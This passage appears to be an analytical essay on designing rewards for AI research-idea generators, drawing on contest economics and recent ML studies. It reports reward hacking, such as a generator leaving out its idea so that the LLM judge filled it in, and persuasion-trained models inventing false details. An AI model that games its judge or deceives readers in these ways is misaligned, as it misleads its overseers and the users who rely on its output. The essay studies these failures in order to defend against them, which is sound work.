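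Contestants could do this because registration was public and did not commit them to submit anything. TopCoder tried to discourage no-shows by paying a bonus to contestants who had delivered acceptable work in at least 80% of their last 15 registrations. This seems to have had little effect, since only about 20% of contestants had a bonus to lose and the pattern was similar without them. Hiding the list of registrants until registration closed would remove the signal, but Archak suspects that public registration is useful overall because it spreads strong contestants across projects.

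In data science contests on Kaggle, entrants can submit predictions many times and see each score on a public leaderboard, so they can keep adjusting a model until it scores well by luck. Kaggle limits the benefit by splitting the test data. According to *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026), the public score typically uses about 70% of the data, and the other 30% decides the winners. A model that fits only the quirks of the public part loses its advantage in the final ranking.

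The split also gives careful entrants a reason to distrust the leaderboard. Masaya Kawamata, who won a Kaggle contest on predicting heart disease, chose models that did consistently well on the leaderboard and in separate validation tests. However, both parts of the test data come from the same data set, so a winning model may still do badly on patients from another hospital.

Votes are easier to manipulate. Kaggle gives users points when others vote for the code they share, so users can gain by voting for themselves, opening second accounts or trading votes with friends. It uses secret algorithms to discount some votes and prevent abuse such as self-voting. Idea platforms that rank suggestions by votes create the same incentive and could use the same remedy.

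Secrecy helps stop people from gaming the judges because they can't easily tell which votes counted. It protects much less in training, where every attempt receives a score and the generator can learn to exploit a flaw that nobody has described. Kaggle's practice of withholding data suggests that developers would be better protected by keeping one judge out of training altogether.

### What a generator found in its judge

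Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to answer research questions taken from computer science papers. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, served as the judge. It compared each proposed idea with the paper's own and gave a reward of 1 if the central method matched and 0 if not.

The researchers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge because the generator kept getting the reward without a good idea. It wrote long proposals, added precise but irrelevant details, or was so vague that a generous reader could see a match. In one case it left out the idea altogether. Because the judge was given the question and the published abstract, it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that that idea matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

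The judge made this mistake because it saw the right answer while still interpreting the proposal, much as an examiner with the answer sheet open can read the right answer into a vague one. An early version of the judge included a moderator that could stop the discussion if a proposal was empty. A developer could also have a separate model summarise the proposal without seeing the abstract, then have the judge compare only that summary with the abstract.

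Salimi and colleagues reduced the false rewards mainly by dividing the work among several copies of the judge model. They tested each version on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. Precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, was 0.85 for a single prompt and 0.906 for a single analyst that broke each idea down into its methods. It reached 1.00 with two analysts that challenged each other and an evaluator that made the decision.

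The judge became more accurate but also stricter. Recall, the share of deserving ideas that get the reward, fell from 0.49 with the single prompt to 0.30 with the final version. Adding a third analyst raised recall to 0.37 but lowered precision to 0.96. In an earlier four-role version, removing the evaluator also gave perfect precision, but the judge then rewarded only 3% of deserving ideas.

A reward for matching a paper is harder to game than a rating for novelty, because the target is fixed and polished writing doesn't make a wrong method match it. The generator couldn't have memorised the answers, since the researchers removed papers that had appeared before its training data ended. But the reward is for rediscovery, so if a question has five good solutions and the paper describes one, the other four earn nothing, even if one of them is better. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the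 reward may favour ideas similar to well-known work.

Experts scored the trained model's ideas higher on average than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The ideas answered 30 open questions from PhD students. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model wrote only one.

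### What perfect precision on 177 cases means

The published recall and accuracy imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved a reward and that the final judge rewarded about 17 of them. Finding no mistakes among those 17 is encouraging, but with 95% confidence it rules out only error rates above 16%, so the final judge's true rate could still be as high as the 15% measured for the single prompt. Salimi and colleagues got perfect precision in all five runs of the test, which shows that the judge is consistent on these ideas but not that it would be right about others.

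They had also used the same 177 ideas to choose among the 50 prompts and 13 arrangements of roles. Like a Kaggle entrant who tunes a model to the public leaderboard, they may have picked a judge that fits these cases unusually well. A new set of labelled ideas would give a fairer estimate.

Rare errors also matter more in training than in a test. About 121 of the 177 ideas did not deserve a reward. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of such ideas would still have a 30% chance of making no mistakes on those 121. But one pass through all 2,476 training questions, with eight ideas for each, produces 19,808 ideas. If most of them are undeserving, a 1% error rate would produce up to 200 false rewards in each pass.

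The larger problem is that the generator changes during training. The 177 ideas in the test came from earlier training runs and included known tricks, so the test shows that the new judge resists those tricks. Training against the new judge can make common a trick that was too rare to appear in the test.

Low recall strengthens the incentive to game the judge. A deserving idea earns the reward only 30% of the time, so a trick that always fools the judge is worth more than three times as much. Salimi and colleagues argue that failing to reward a good idea does less harm than rewarding a bad one, but that is reasonable only if no trick works.

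The best check is to sample new ideas from the generator during training and have experts read the ones the judge rewards. If they find no mistakes in 300 rewarded ideas, the error rate is probably below 1%. This result applies only to the generator at the time of sampling, so the developer has to repeat the check as training continues.

### Removing the polish before scoring

Before the reward model in *TIGER* scores an idea, a rewriting model has to remove promotional language and unjustified certainty without changing the scientific content. The full reward is

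$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the predicted preference of the researcher. A separate judge gives the scores $s_d$, from 0 to 4, for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. An idea loses up to 1 point on each of these. It also loses 2 points for an invalid format and up to 2 for length, starting at 2,000 characters.

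The researchers trained three more generators, each without one part of the reward, to see which parts mattered. GPT-5.6 Terra, the AI model whose judgments the reward imitated, then compared their ideas for 76 research requests with those from the generator trained with the full reward.

| Part removed | Complete version preferred |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 (91%) |
| Taste reward | 51 of 76 (67%) |
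| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 (59%) |

The quality judge made by far the largest difference. Without it, the generator was rewarded for ideas that the reward model predicted Terra would prefer, but Terra rarely preferred the ideas it produced, which suggests that the generator had learned to exploit the reward model. The benefit of rewriting is uncertain, since a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 31 would occur by chance about one time in seven.

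The comparison may also understate the effect of rewriting. If the generator trained without rewriting had learned a more persuasive style, that style could have influenced Terra too. The standard instructions already tell the generator to use plain, restrained language, so rewriting has less to remove. A clearer test would drop that instruction, rewrite both generators' ideas, and have people compare them.

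Rewriting protects only part of the reward, because the quality judge reads the original text. That judge must instead support every score by citing numbered passages from the idea and, where relevant, the literature review. This makes it harder to give a high score based on a general impression of quality, although the judge can still misread a passage it cites.

Evidence that people prefer the tailored ideas is limited. The two PhD students chose the ideas tailored to them over GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, and neither result is clearly different from chance. Signs of successful tailoring were stronger for the AI raters, each of which preferred the generator trained for it over those trained for other AI raters in 63% to 97% of cases.

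### When false claims win

Plain wording does not help if the claims are false. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Readers choose between such texts much as a judge chooses between proposals. The models were told to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who each picked one. Training then taught the model to imitate the more popular message and, in a second version, also to predict the audience's comments.

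GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows results for the second version, with win rates against the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
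| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are actually percentage points above a 50% win rate. The social media figures both come from one model trained in one way, but the sales and vote pairs each combine results from different models or training methods.

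Some of the increases are also very small. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 in 1,024. In two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches, the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The increase in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, is much more convincing.

The simulated audience didn't penalize the models for inventing details, because it saw only their messages, not the product descriptions or news articles behind them. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when its source didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Similarly, a judge without access to the literature can't check a research proposal's claim that nobody has studied the question before.

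The results depend on how the researchers simulated the audience. When they described its members by age, education and income instead of by short biographies, training still raised win rates, but election disinformation did not increase on average. Social media disinformation rose by 9% on average, compared with 71% when they used biographies, and misleading sales pitches rose by 18%, compared with 29%.

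El and Zou tested one model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the same share as in the simulation. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to people, but the same people might not accept deception in a real purchase, when they can read reviews or return the product. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They add that an AI audience may favour text in its own style, which would be similar to the self-vote.

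### Do steeper prizes reduce manipulation?

Qiu and colleagues reach a surprising conclusion about prizes. In their model, paying more for higher ranks reduces manipulation. Each contestant divides effort between creative work $a$, such as devising a new method, and routine work $b$, such as trying many standard settings. Average performance is

$$\mu = \nu(a, \theta) + \xi(b; \gamma)$$

where $\theta$ is the contestant's ability and $\gamma$ the capability of AI tools. The result rests on these assumptions:

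- Creative work achieves more for able contestants. Routine work achieves the same for everyone, and better AI makes it more productive.
- Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and an hour of either costs the contestant the same.
- The sponsor wants creative work but sees only performance, which also depends on luck.
- Contestants value good performance for its own sake, for example because it helps their reputation, as well as the prize.

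In this model, a contestant manipulates performance if competition leads them to do more routine work, but no more creative work, than they would have done alone. Only contestants with low ability do this. If AI becomes capable enough, nobody does creative work, and performance no longer indicates who has high ability.

Steeper prizes help because routine work yields less with each additional hour. Suppose that routine work adds points at a rate of $4/(1+b)$ after $b$ hours of it, and creative work at a rate of $1/(1+a)$ after $a$ hours. Somebody who works for two hours does only routine work. After three hours of routine work, both kinds are equally productive, and any further time is best split between them. If a steeper prize persuades this person to work for five hours, they spend 4.6 hours on routine work and 0.4 on creative work.

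The contestant no longer counts as manipulating but now does more than twice as much routine work. The model predicts that fewer people will rely on routine work alone, but it does not predict less routine work. If better AI tools raised the rate to, say, $10/(1+b)$, the contestant would start creative work only after nine hours of routine work.

Prizes also count as "steeper" here only if no gap between neighbouring ranks shrinks. Replacing prizes of 5, 5 and 0 with 10, 0 and 0 doesn't qualify, because the gap between second and third place falls from 5 to 0. If last place already earns nothing, steeper prizes always cost the sponsor more. We can't tell from the model whether a fixed budget should go to one winner or several.

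The evidence from Kaggle supports the assumptions more than the conclusion. Qiu and colleagues used language models to count the techniques in about 1,300 programs from 28 contests. Within the same contest, expert programmers used 0.4 more creative techniques than others and about the same number of routine ones. The researchers did not test whether steeper prizes changed this. The labels are also uncertain, since a check with a stronger language model confirmed only 63% of the techniques first labeled creative.

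### Why a rare exploit is different

The argument for steep prizes is weaker for an AI generator, which needs no compensation for effort and may find that a trick that fools the judge works just as well when repeated. The model behind that argument also leaves out tricks that usually fail but occasionally earn a top score. A top-heavy reward favours these tricks for the same reason it favours worthwhile risks.

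Suppose nine honest proposals score around 6, with a standard deviation of 1. A tenth tries a trick that scores 10 three times in ten and 2 otherwise. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Each honest proposal | Trick |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Equal steps from 0 for last place to 1 for first | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 1 for first place, 0 for the rest | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Lead over the best of the others | 0.04 | 0.75 |

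Rewarding the score or using equal steps would make the trick rarer, while the two top-heavy rules would make it more common. In this example, the trick must work more than half the time to increase the expected reward under the first two rules, but only more than one time in ten if the whole reward goes to first place. Most tricks are probably unreliable when they first appear, so a flatter reward may stop them before training makes them reliable, but it would not stop one that already works nearly every time.

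The reasoning of Qiu and colleagues does apply when an easy gain has a limit. If good formatting can add at most 1 point and a better experiment can add 4, a generator that has perfected its formatting can improve its rank only through the experiment. A developer can set such limits, for example by capping the points for formatting or, as *TIGER* does, by penalizing extra length.

If only first place earns a reward, one careful check of each group's winner is enough. Suppose the check catches the trick in the example 80% of the time and gives first place to the runner-up instead. The trick's average reward falls from 0.30 to 0.06, while honest proposals earn 0.10 each. The check has to catch more than two thirds of the successful tricks for honest proposals to earn more than the trick.

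It should also have different weaknesses from the judge. In *Debate as Reward*, the analysts and the evaluator are all copies of GPT-OSS-120B. In *TIGER*, the reward model, the rewriting model and the quality judge all start from Qwen3.8-27B. An error from the shared model may go undetected in every role, but a judge from another model family, or a human expert, is more likely to catch it.

A developer can keep one judge out of training, much as Kaggle withholds data from competitors. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the withheld judge's scores level off or fall, the generator is probably learning to exploit the training judge instead of writing better proposals. The developer can then stop training and look at what has changed in the texts. If the developer repeatedly uses the withheld judge to choose between versions, those choices gradually overfit to it, as they would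 to a public leaderboard, so the judge needs replacing from time to time.

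## Why do rewarded proposals grow alike?

A generator's proposals can become nearly identical during training even if it never games the judge. Researchers call this diversity collapse. The term describes the whole set of proposals, so each one could still be novel compared with existing work. One of the clearest cases is the experiment mentioned earlier, which had no judge and rewarded ideas for training AI models according to their measured results.

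### Running every idea

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes this experiment, which is also part of the dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*. The Stanford researchers gave a generator a working program for training a small language model and asked for ideas to improve it. On one task, the program used GRPO to teach a model to solve mathematics problems, and the score was the model's accuracy on a separate set of problems. On the other, the program trained a model from scratch on web text for 25 minutes. The score was 1 divided by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The generator could suggest anything from a changed setting to a new algorithm. Each idea then went through these steps:

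1. A coding model writes ten versions of the necessary changes to the program and revises those that don't fit.
2. A scheduler takes a version that fits, finds free processors and starts the training run.
3. The result of the run becomes the reward. An idea that crashes gets 0.

The generator was Qwen3-30B. GRPO compared 256 ideas at a time on the mathematics task and 128 on the text task. During early development, some ideas had let the small model see the text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers made it predict one token at a time in the final test.

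The generator's ideas became less varied as the average reward rose and the best reward did not. On the text task, the researchers read the ideas and found that most came to propose one of two simple changes. One replaced the model's method of rescaling its internal numbers with another standard method, and the other averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. Together, these changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds.

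The generator's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter on both tasks, though the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 rounds, ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which crash more often, so training favoured shorter reasoning.

### How small advantages add up

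If idea $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$ and earns $r_i$ on average, the generator's average reward is

$$J = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

Nothing in this sum rewards variety. The sum is highest when the generator always writes the idea with the highest average reward, even if another idea is almost as good.

Training also favors ideas that are already common. Suppose the generator chooses from a fixed list of ideas, with one adjustable parameter for each. Ordinary training on the average reward then changes the parameter for idea $i$ in proportion to $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $p_i$ is the idea's probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $J$ is the average reward. The parameter for an idea that comes up 30% of the time therefore changes thirty times as much as the parameter for an equally good idea that comes up 1% of the time. An idea that comes up once in a thousand samples is missing from 88% of groups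 of 128 samples, and training can't reinforce it in those groups.

Even a small push in each round can make proposals grow alike. In the experiment, the odds of getting one of the two common ideas rose from 51:77 to 119:9, a factor of 20. A steady increase of 4.5% per round would raise the odds that much in 68 rounds.

The reward on the text task strongly favoured safe ideas. The original program scored about 0.307, and the best idea in the paper scored about 0.318. That idea therefore gained only 0.011, while a crash lost 0.307. An idea that good would have to run successfully at least 96.5% of the time to match the average reward of a trivial change that always runs but improves nothing.

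Fewer crashes could explain the whole rise in the average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246. Both figures are below the original program's score because crashes count as 0. If every idea that ran had scored 0.307, these averages would mean that 63% of ideas ran at the start and 80% at the end.

Risky ideas carried a smaller penalty on the mathematics task. The original program reached 48.0% accuracy and the best idea 69.4%, so an idea that good would need to run only 69% of the time to break even. The generator's reasoning got shorter on this task too, but the researchers published a count of repeated ideas only for the text task.

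More accurate measurement would not have prevented the collapse, because the reward came from real training runs and the two common ideas earned it legitimately. A better coding model would have helped ambitious ideas, since the researchers say some promising ones failed only because the coding model could not implement them. But even if every idea ran without crashing, repeating a single idea would still give the highest average reward.

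The experiment used only one prompt per task, so the generator never had to adapt its ideas to a new question. Training on thousands of research questions might reduce the variety of ideas less, though a generator could also learn to propose the same method for every question. The researchers tried penalising similar ideas and showing the generator its earlier ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds.

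### A search that reserves room for new ideas

The same researchers also tried evolutionary search, which reuses good ideas without retraining the generator. The first round consists entirely of new ideas. In later rounds, the generator has to produce some samples by combining the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the original program, which are included in its prompt. For the rest, it gets a random selection of earlier ideas and has to write something completely different. The split starts at half and half, and the share for new ideas gradually shrinks.

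| | Accuracy on mathematics | Time to reach the target loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result on mathematics comes from a Stanford course that assigned the same task. The human result on text comes from a public speed contest, where people had achieved far shorter times than any the search found.

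A crash does much less harm in this kind of search, because it wastes one sample without making the generator less likely to write ambitious ideas later. The search also needed far fewer ideas than training did, with 500 instead of roughly 10,000 on the mathematics task and 800 instead of roughly 8,700 on the text task. With GPT-5 as the generator, it beat best-of-n on the text task for the same number of samples.

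However, the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are much stronger models than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison with training is unfair. The researchers also did not run a search without the share for new ideas, so it is unclear how much that share contributed.

Some of the searches also narrowed. Sonnet found early that a simplified version of GRPO worked better than the standard one, and it used this finding in every later round. About 41% of its ideas on the mathematics task only changed settings, compared with 4% for Opus and 5% for GPT-5. Its search produced the winning result of 69.4% by the second round after the initial batch, then stopped improving. Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

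### Do different models have different ideas?

On the text task, the two common ideas made up 40% of Qwen's samples before any training, so the generator started out fairly narrow. Using models from several companies might add some variety, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found less variety between models than one might expect. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time.

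One study measured the similarity of AI answers with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from the same model to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos.

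AI judges and reward models may also make proposals more alike. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that these systems agreed less well with people on answers of similar quality. They warn that a reward model can give different scores to answers people like equally, and training then favours one for no good reason.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs scored above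 0.8. The models do repeat themselves, but comparing their answers with answers to unrelated requests overstates how much.

Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the ideas in 2,150 of the original answers about time and found that 90% compared time to a river. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% did. The rest used many rarer comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this topic makes the models look less varied than they usually are.

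Neither study shows that models' answers are less varied than people's. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also found that changing the prompt could make answers look more varied without adding many ideas. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety. It also reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A developer who measures diversity by the similarity of texts could therefore mistake new wording for new ideas. (These were short creative requests, and research proposals may behave differently.)

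### What ratings do to designers

People also have to choose between repeating what worked and trying something new. Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, studied this choice in 4,294 online contests for company logos. A typical contest had about 35 designers, 115 designs and a single prize of a few hundred dollars. The sponsor could rate any design from one to five stars during the contest, and everyone could see the ratings.

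In Gross's model, a designer with one entry can either rework it or start again. Designers rework the entry if they learn that it is good. If they learn that it is poor, or get no rating, they start again, because another version of a poor design would also be poor. Ratings therefore make successful designers more likely to repeat themselves.

Some designers saw the rating of their first design before submitting a second, and others did not. Gross compared the two groups and found that ratings helped most when the first design was poor.

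| Rating of first design | Second design better, rating not seen | Second design better, rating seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

Ratings also made designers leave. Those with low ratings were less likely to continue, and even the best tended to stop when the ratings showed that they were almost certain to win or to lose. Gross simulated contests under different rules to weigh these effects. Rating every design produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as rating none. Private ratings did better still, because designers could learn from their own ratings without seeing how strong the competition was.

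This study measured the designs' quality but not their similarity. Gross examined originality in a companion paper, *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), and found that some competition led designers to try new ideas instead of tweaking their earlier work, but heavy competition led them to give up.

### When contestants can see one another's entries

Seeing a rival's rating differs from seeing the rival's solution. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of showing solutions in a two-week TopCoder contest. Contestants had to write a fast, accurate program for analysing genetic sequences, and an automatic test scored every submission.

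The researchers randomly assigned 733 members to three groups of equal size and similar skill. One group could not see anyone else's code during the contest. Another could read every submission as soon as it arrived, and half of its prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners had used. The third worked in secret for the first week and in the open for the second.

| | Code hidden | Hidden, then open | Code open |
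|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

When contestants could see each other's code, fewer people took part and they tried 30% fewer approaches, but the best program was much better. Contestants read the leading programs and improved them, so their scores rose together. When the code was hidden, scores moved up and down independently, and many contestants spent time on approaches that didn't work well.

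Some of the loss of variety with open code comes from having fewer submissions. The probability that two submissions picked at random used the same approach was 9.9% with hidden code and 14.9% with open code. If the open group had tried approaches in the same proportions as the hidden group, its 99 submissions would have given about 10.5%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from people converging on the same approaches, although this calculation treats each person's submissions as independent.

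Only one group worked under each rule, so chance could account for some of these differences. The task also suited copying, because contestants could improve a program step by step and reliably test whether each change had helped. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher score under open code may not carry over to other problems, especially those where people could settle too early on a mediocre approach.

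### Showing a generator scores and rival proposals

The open contest and Qwen's training both became less varied, but the contest still produced a better winner, while the training did not improve Qwen's best idea. This is probably because the contestants copied the highest-scoring programs and then improved them, whereas GRPO reinforced the ideas with the best average reward. Those were mostly simple changes that rarely crashed, and GRPO had no step for combining or improving them. Evolutionary search is closer to the open contest, because its generator takes successful ideas as input and builds on them.

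A generator might gain more than people do from seeing rival proposals. The open contest had less than a third as many submissions as the hidden one, but a developer can show a generator every earlier proposal and still sample as many new ones. Private ratings are less useful for a generator, because their advantage in Gross's simulations came from not discouraging anyone. When Gross simulated ratings that helped designers improve but never made them leave, the number of top-rated designs rose nearly ninefold. That simulation is the closest to a generator's situation, but applying its result to a generator assumes that a model learns from ratings as well as a designer does.

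Hiding proposals probably does less to preserve variety among AI samples than among people, because the samples all come from one model. A developer also cannot hide the scores from a generator in training, since every update depends on them even if they never appear in the prompt.

The group that worked in secret for the first week tried almost as many approaches as the hidden group and had a better winner. Its median score was also the highest of the three groups. This suggests generating a first batch of proposals without showing the generator any earlier ones, and only then letting it build on the best, as the evolutionary search did. The method depends on knowing which proposals are best. A test could establish this in the programming contest and the search, but for most proposals a judge would have to choose, and building on the judge's favorites could also spread the judge's mistakes.

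## Which rewards pay for different proposals?

An ordinary reward encourages a generator to repeat its best idea, because each proposal's reward depends only on its own score. A developer who wants variety has to make the reward for one proposal depend on what the others contain. Economists have worked out how a prize can do this when two suppliers compete. Researchers have tried similar rewards on language models, but GRPO can cancel some or all of their effect.

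### Why a fixed prize draws rivals together

The Yom Kippur War of 1973 showed how vulnerable American aircraft were to Soviet-made radar-guided missiles. General Dynamics responded with electronic countermeasures, while Northrop and later Lockheed tried to build planes that radar could hardly detect. *Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) gives this as an example of a problem where nobody knows the best approach in advance. In such cases, a buyer who can choose between two different attempts is more likely to get a very good one.

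Their model places every possible approach on a line from 0 to 1. One point on the line is ideal, but nobody knows which until the suppliers have finished their work. Each of two suppliers chooses an approach $v_i$, and the quality of the result falls with its distance from the ideal point $x^*$:

$$q_i = Q - b\,|v_i - x^*|$$

Here $Q$ is the highest possible quality and $b$ is how quickly quality falls. All approaches cost the same. The buyer can see which result is better but can't write a contract that depends on the approach or the quality.

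Take $Q = 10$ and $b = 8$, and suppose the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

| Approaches | Average quality of each result | Average quality of the better result |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Spreading out makes each supplier's work a little worse on average but gives the buyer a better choice. No other pair of approaches does better than 0.25 and 0.75.

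A fixed prize for the better result leads both suppliers to choose 0.5, rather than 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.25 and 0.75, each wins half the time. If the first supplier moves to 0.35, it is closer to every ideal point below 0.55, so its chance of winning rises to 55%. The second supplier then gains by moving inwards too, and this continues until both are at 0.5. A larger prize doesn't prevent this, because a narrow win still earns as much as a wide one. The same logic draws two political parties towards the median voter.

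With more than three suppliers, a fixed prize produces some variety, though less than would be best. Letina and Schmutzler find that adding a second prize increases duplication.

### A bonus for winning clearly

They propose a bonus tournament instead, which works like this:

1. The buyer announces a low price and a high price.
2. The suppliers choose their approaches and do the research, and everyone sees the quality of both results.
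3. Each supplier asks for one of the two prices.
4. The buyer takes the offer with the largest difference between quality and price.

Suppose the prices are 0 and 4, and the buyer would pay 1 for each extra point of quality. A supplier can get the high price only if its quality is at least 4 points above the other supplier's. With approaches at 0.25 and 0.75, the first supplier leads by exactly 4 points whenever the ideal point is at or below 0.25, so it earns 4 a quarter of the time. The second supplier also earns 4 a quarter of the time, when the ideal point is at or above 0.75.

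Neither supplier gains by moving. If the first supplier moves inwards to 0.3, its lead can never exceed 3.6, so it never earns the bonus. If it moves outwards to 0.2, its chance of earning the bonus drops from 25% to 22.5%.

The low price can be above zero. In this example, the buyer can add an ordinary prize of up to 4 for every win and still get variety. With a larger ordinary prize, a supplier would earn more by giving up the bonus and moving right next to its rival, where it would win three quarters of the time.

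The buyer could also hold an auction in which suppliers name any price once they know the quality. The better supplier then asks for its lead in quality over the rival. On average, a supplier therefore earns the quality of the better result minus the quality of its rival's result. Since it can't change the rival's result, it earns most by making the better of the two results as good as possible, so the auction also leads to 0.25 and 0.75. But the auction costs the buyer more, as the next table shows for research that costs each supplier 1.

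| Rule | Average quality bought | Average total payment | Left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize of 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Bonus tournament | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Auction | 9 | 3 | 6 |

If research cost only 0.5, the buyer would do even better with a smaller bonus of about 1.2. The suppliers would then choose approaches at about 0.43 and 0.57. That is less variety than would be best, but the buyer would pay them less and keep 7.5. This reason for accepting less variety doesn't apply to training a generator, because training rewards aren't money.

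In the model, suppliers must know each other's quality before they name a price. This happens in some real contests. The US Air Force, for example, has compared prototypes in public test flights. However, Letina and Schmutzler know of no contest that pays such a bonus.

### When contestants already differ

The suppliers in this model are identical, so nothing keeps their approaches different. In *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers* (Protopappas and Rietzke, 2025), each supplier has a specialism, an approach it can use at no cost, and its costs rise the further it moves from that approach. In the paper's example, a firm that makes small wearable devices and one that makes tablets compete to design a mobile phone.

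A fixed prize can then work very well if the buyer keeps it small enough to preserve variety. Suppose the specialisms are at 0.1 and 0.9, and moving a distance $d$ costs a supplier $16d^2$. A prize of 3.2 brings the suppliers to 0.15 and 0.85, the best pair once their costs are counted. A prize of 12.8 brings them to 0.3 and 0.7. This raises the average quality of the better result only from 8.84 to 8.96, while the suppliers' combined costs rise from 0.08 to 1.28.

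This works best when the specialisms are far apart and neither supplier has an advantage, such as lower costs. If the specialisms are very close, the buyer can offer a prize to just one supplier. The buyer can use the other supplier's result for free, so it will pay the prize only if the first supplier's result is better by more than the prize. That gives the first supplier a reason to try something different. As in the earlier model, an auction gives the right incentives more generally, but it may leave the suppliers with more of the money.

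Samples from one generator have no separate specialisms. Models from different companies might have them, although their similar answers to open-ended requests suggest that they are more alike than a phone designer and a tablet designer. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference version works a little like the cost of leaving a specialism. A developer who trained several different models, each with its own penalty, might preserve some variety even with an ordinary reward for the best proposal. This suggestion rests only on an analogy, and an experiment would have to test it.

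### How GRPO weakens a bonus for being different

With a single generator, one way to encourage different proposals is to give each a bonus for its average distance from the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO removes at least half of this bonus.

A proposal can affect two kinds of reward. Let $y$ be one proposal in a group of $K$, and call it number 1. Its own value is the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality is the total reward that its groupmates can expect:

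$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_1 \mid y\,], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_2 + \dots + r_K \mid y\,]$$

For example, a proposal with an unusual method earns a large bonus. It also raises its groupmates' bonuses, because each of them now differs from one more proposal.

In expectation, training makes $y$ more or less likely according to

$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)$$

If the aim is to raise the group's average reward, $\alpha$ should be $+1$, because a point earned by a groupmate is worth as much as a point earned by $y$. In GRPO, $\alpha$ is $-1/(K-1)$. The reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is

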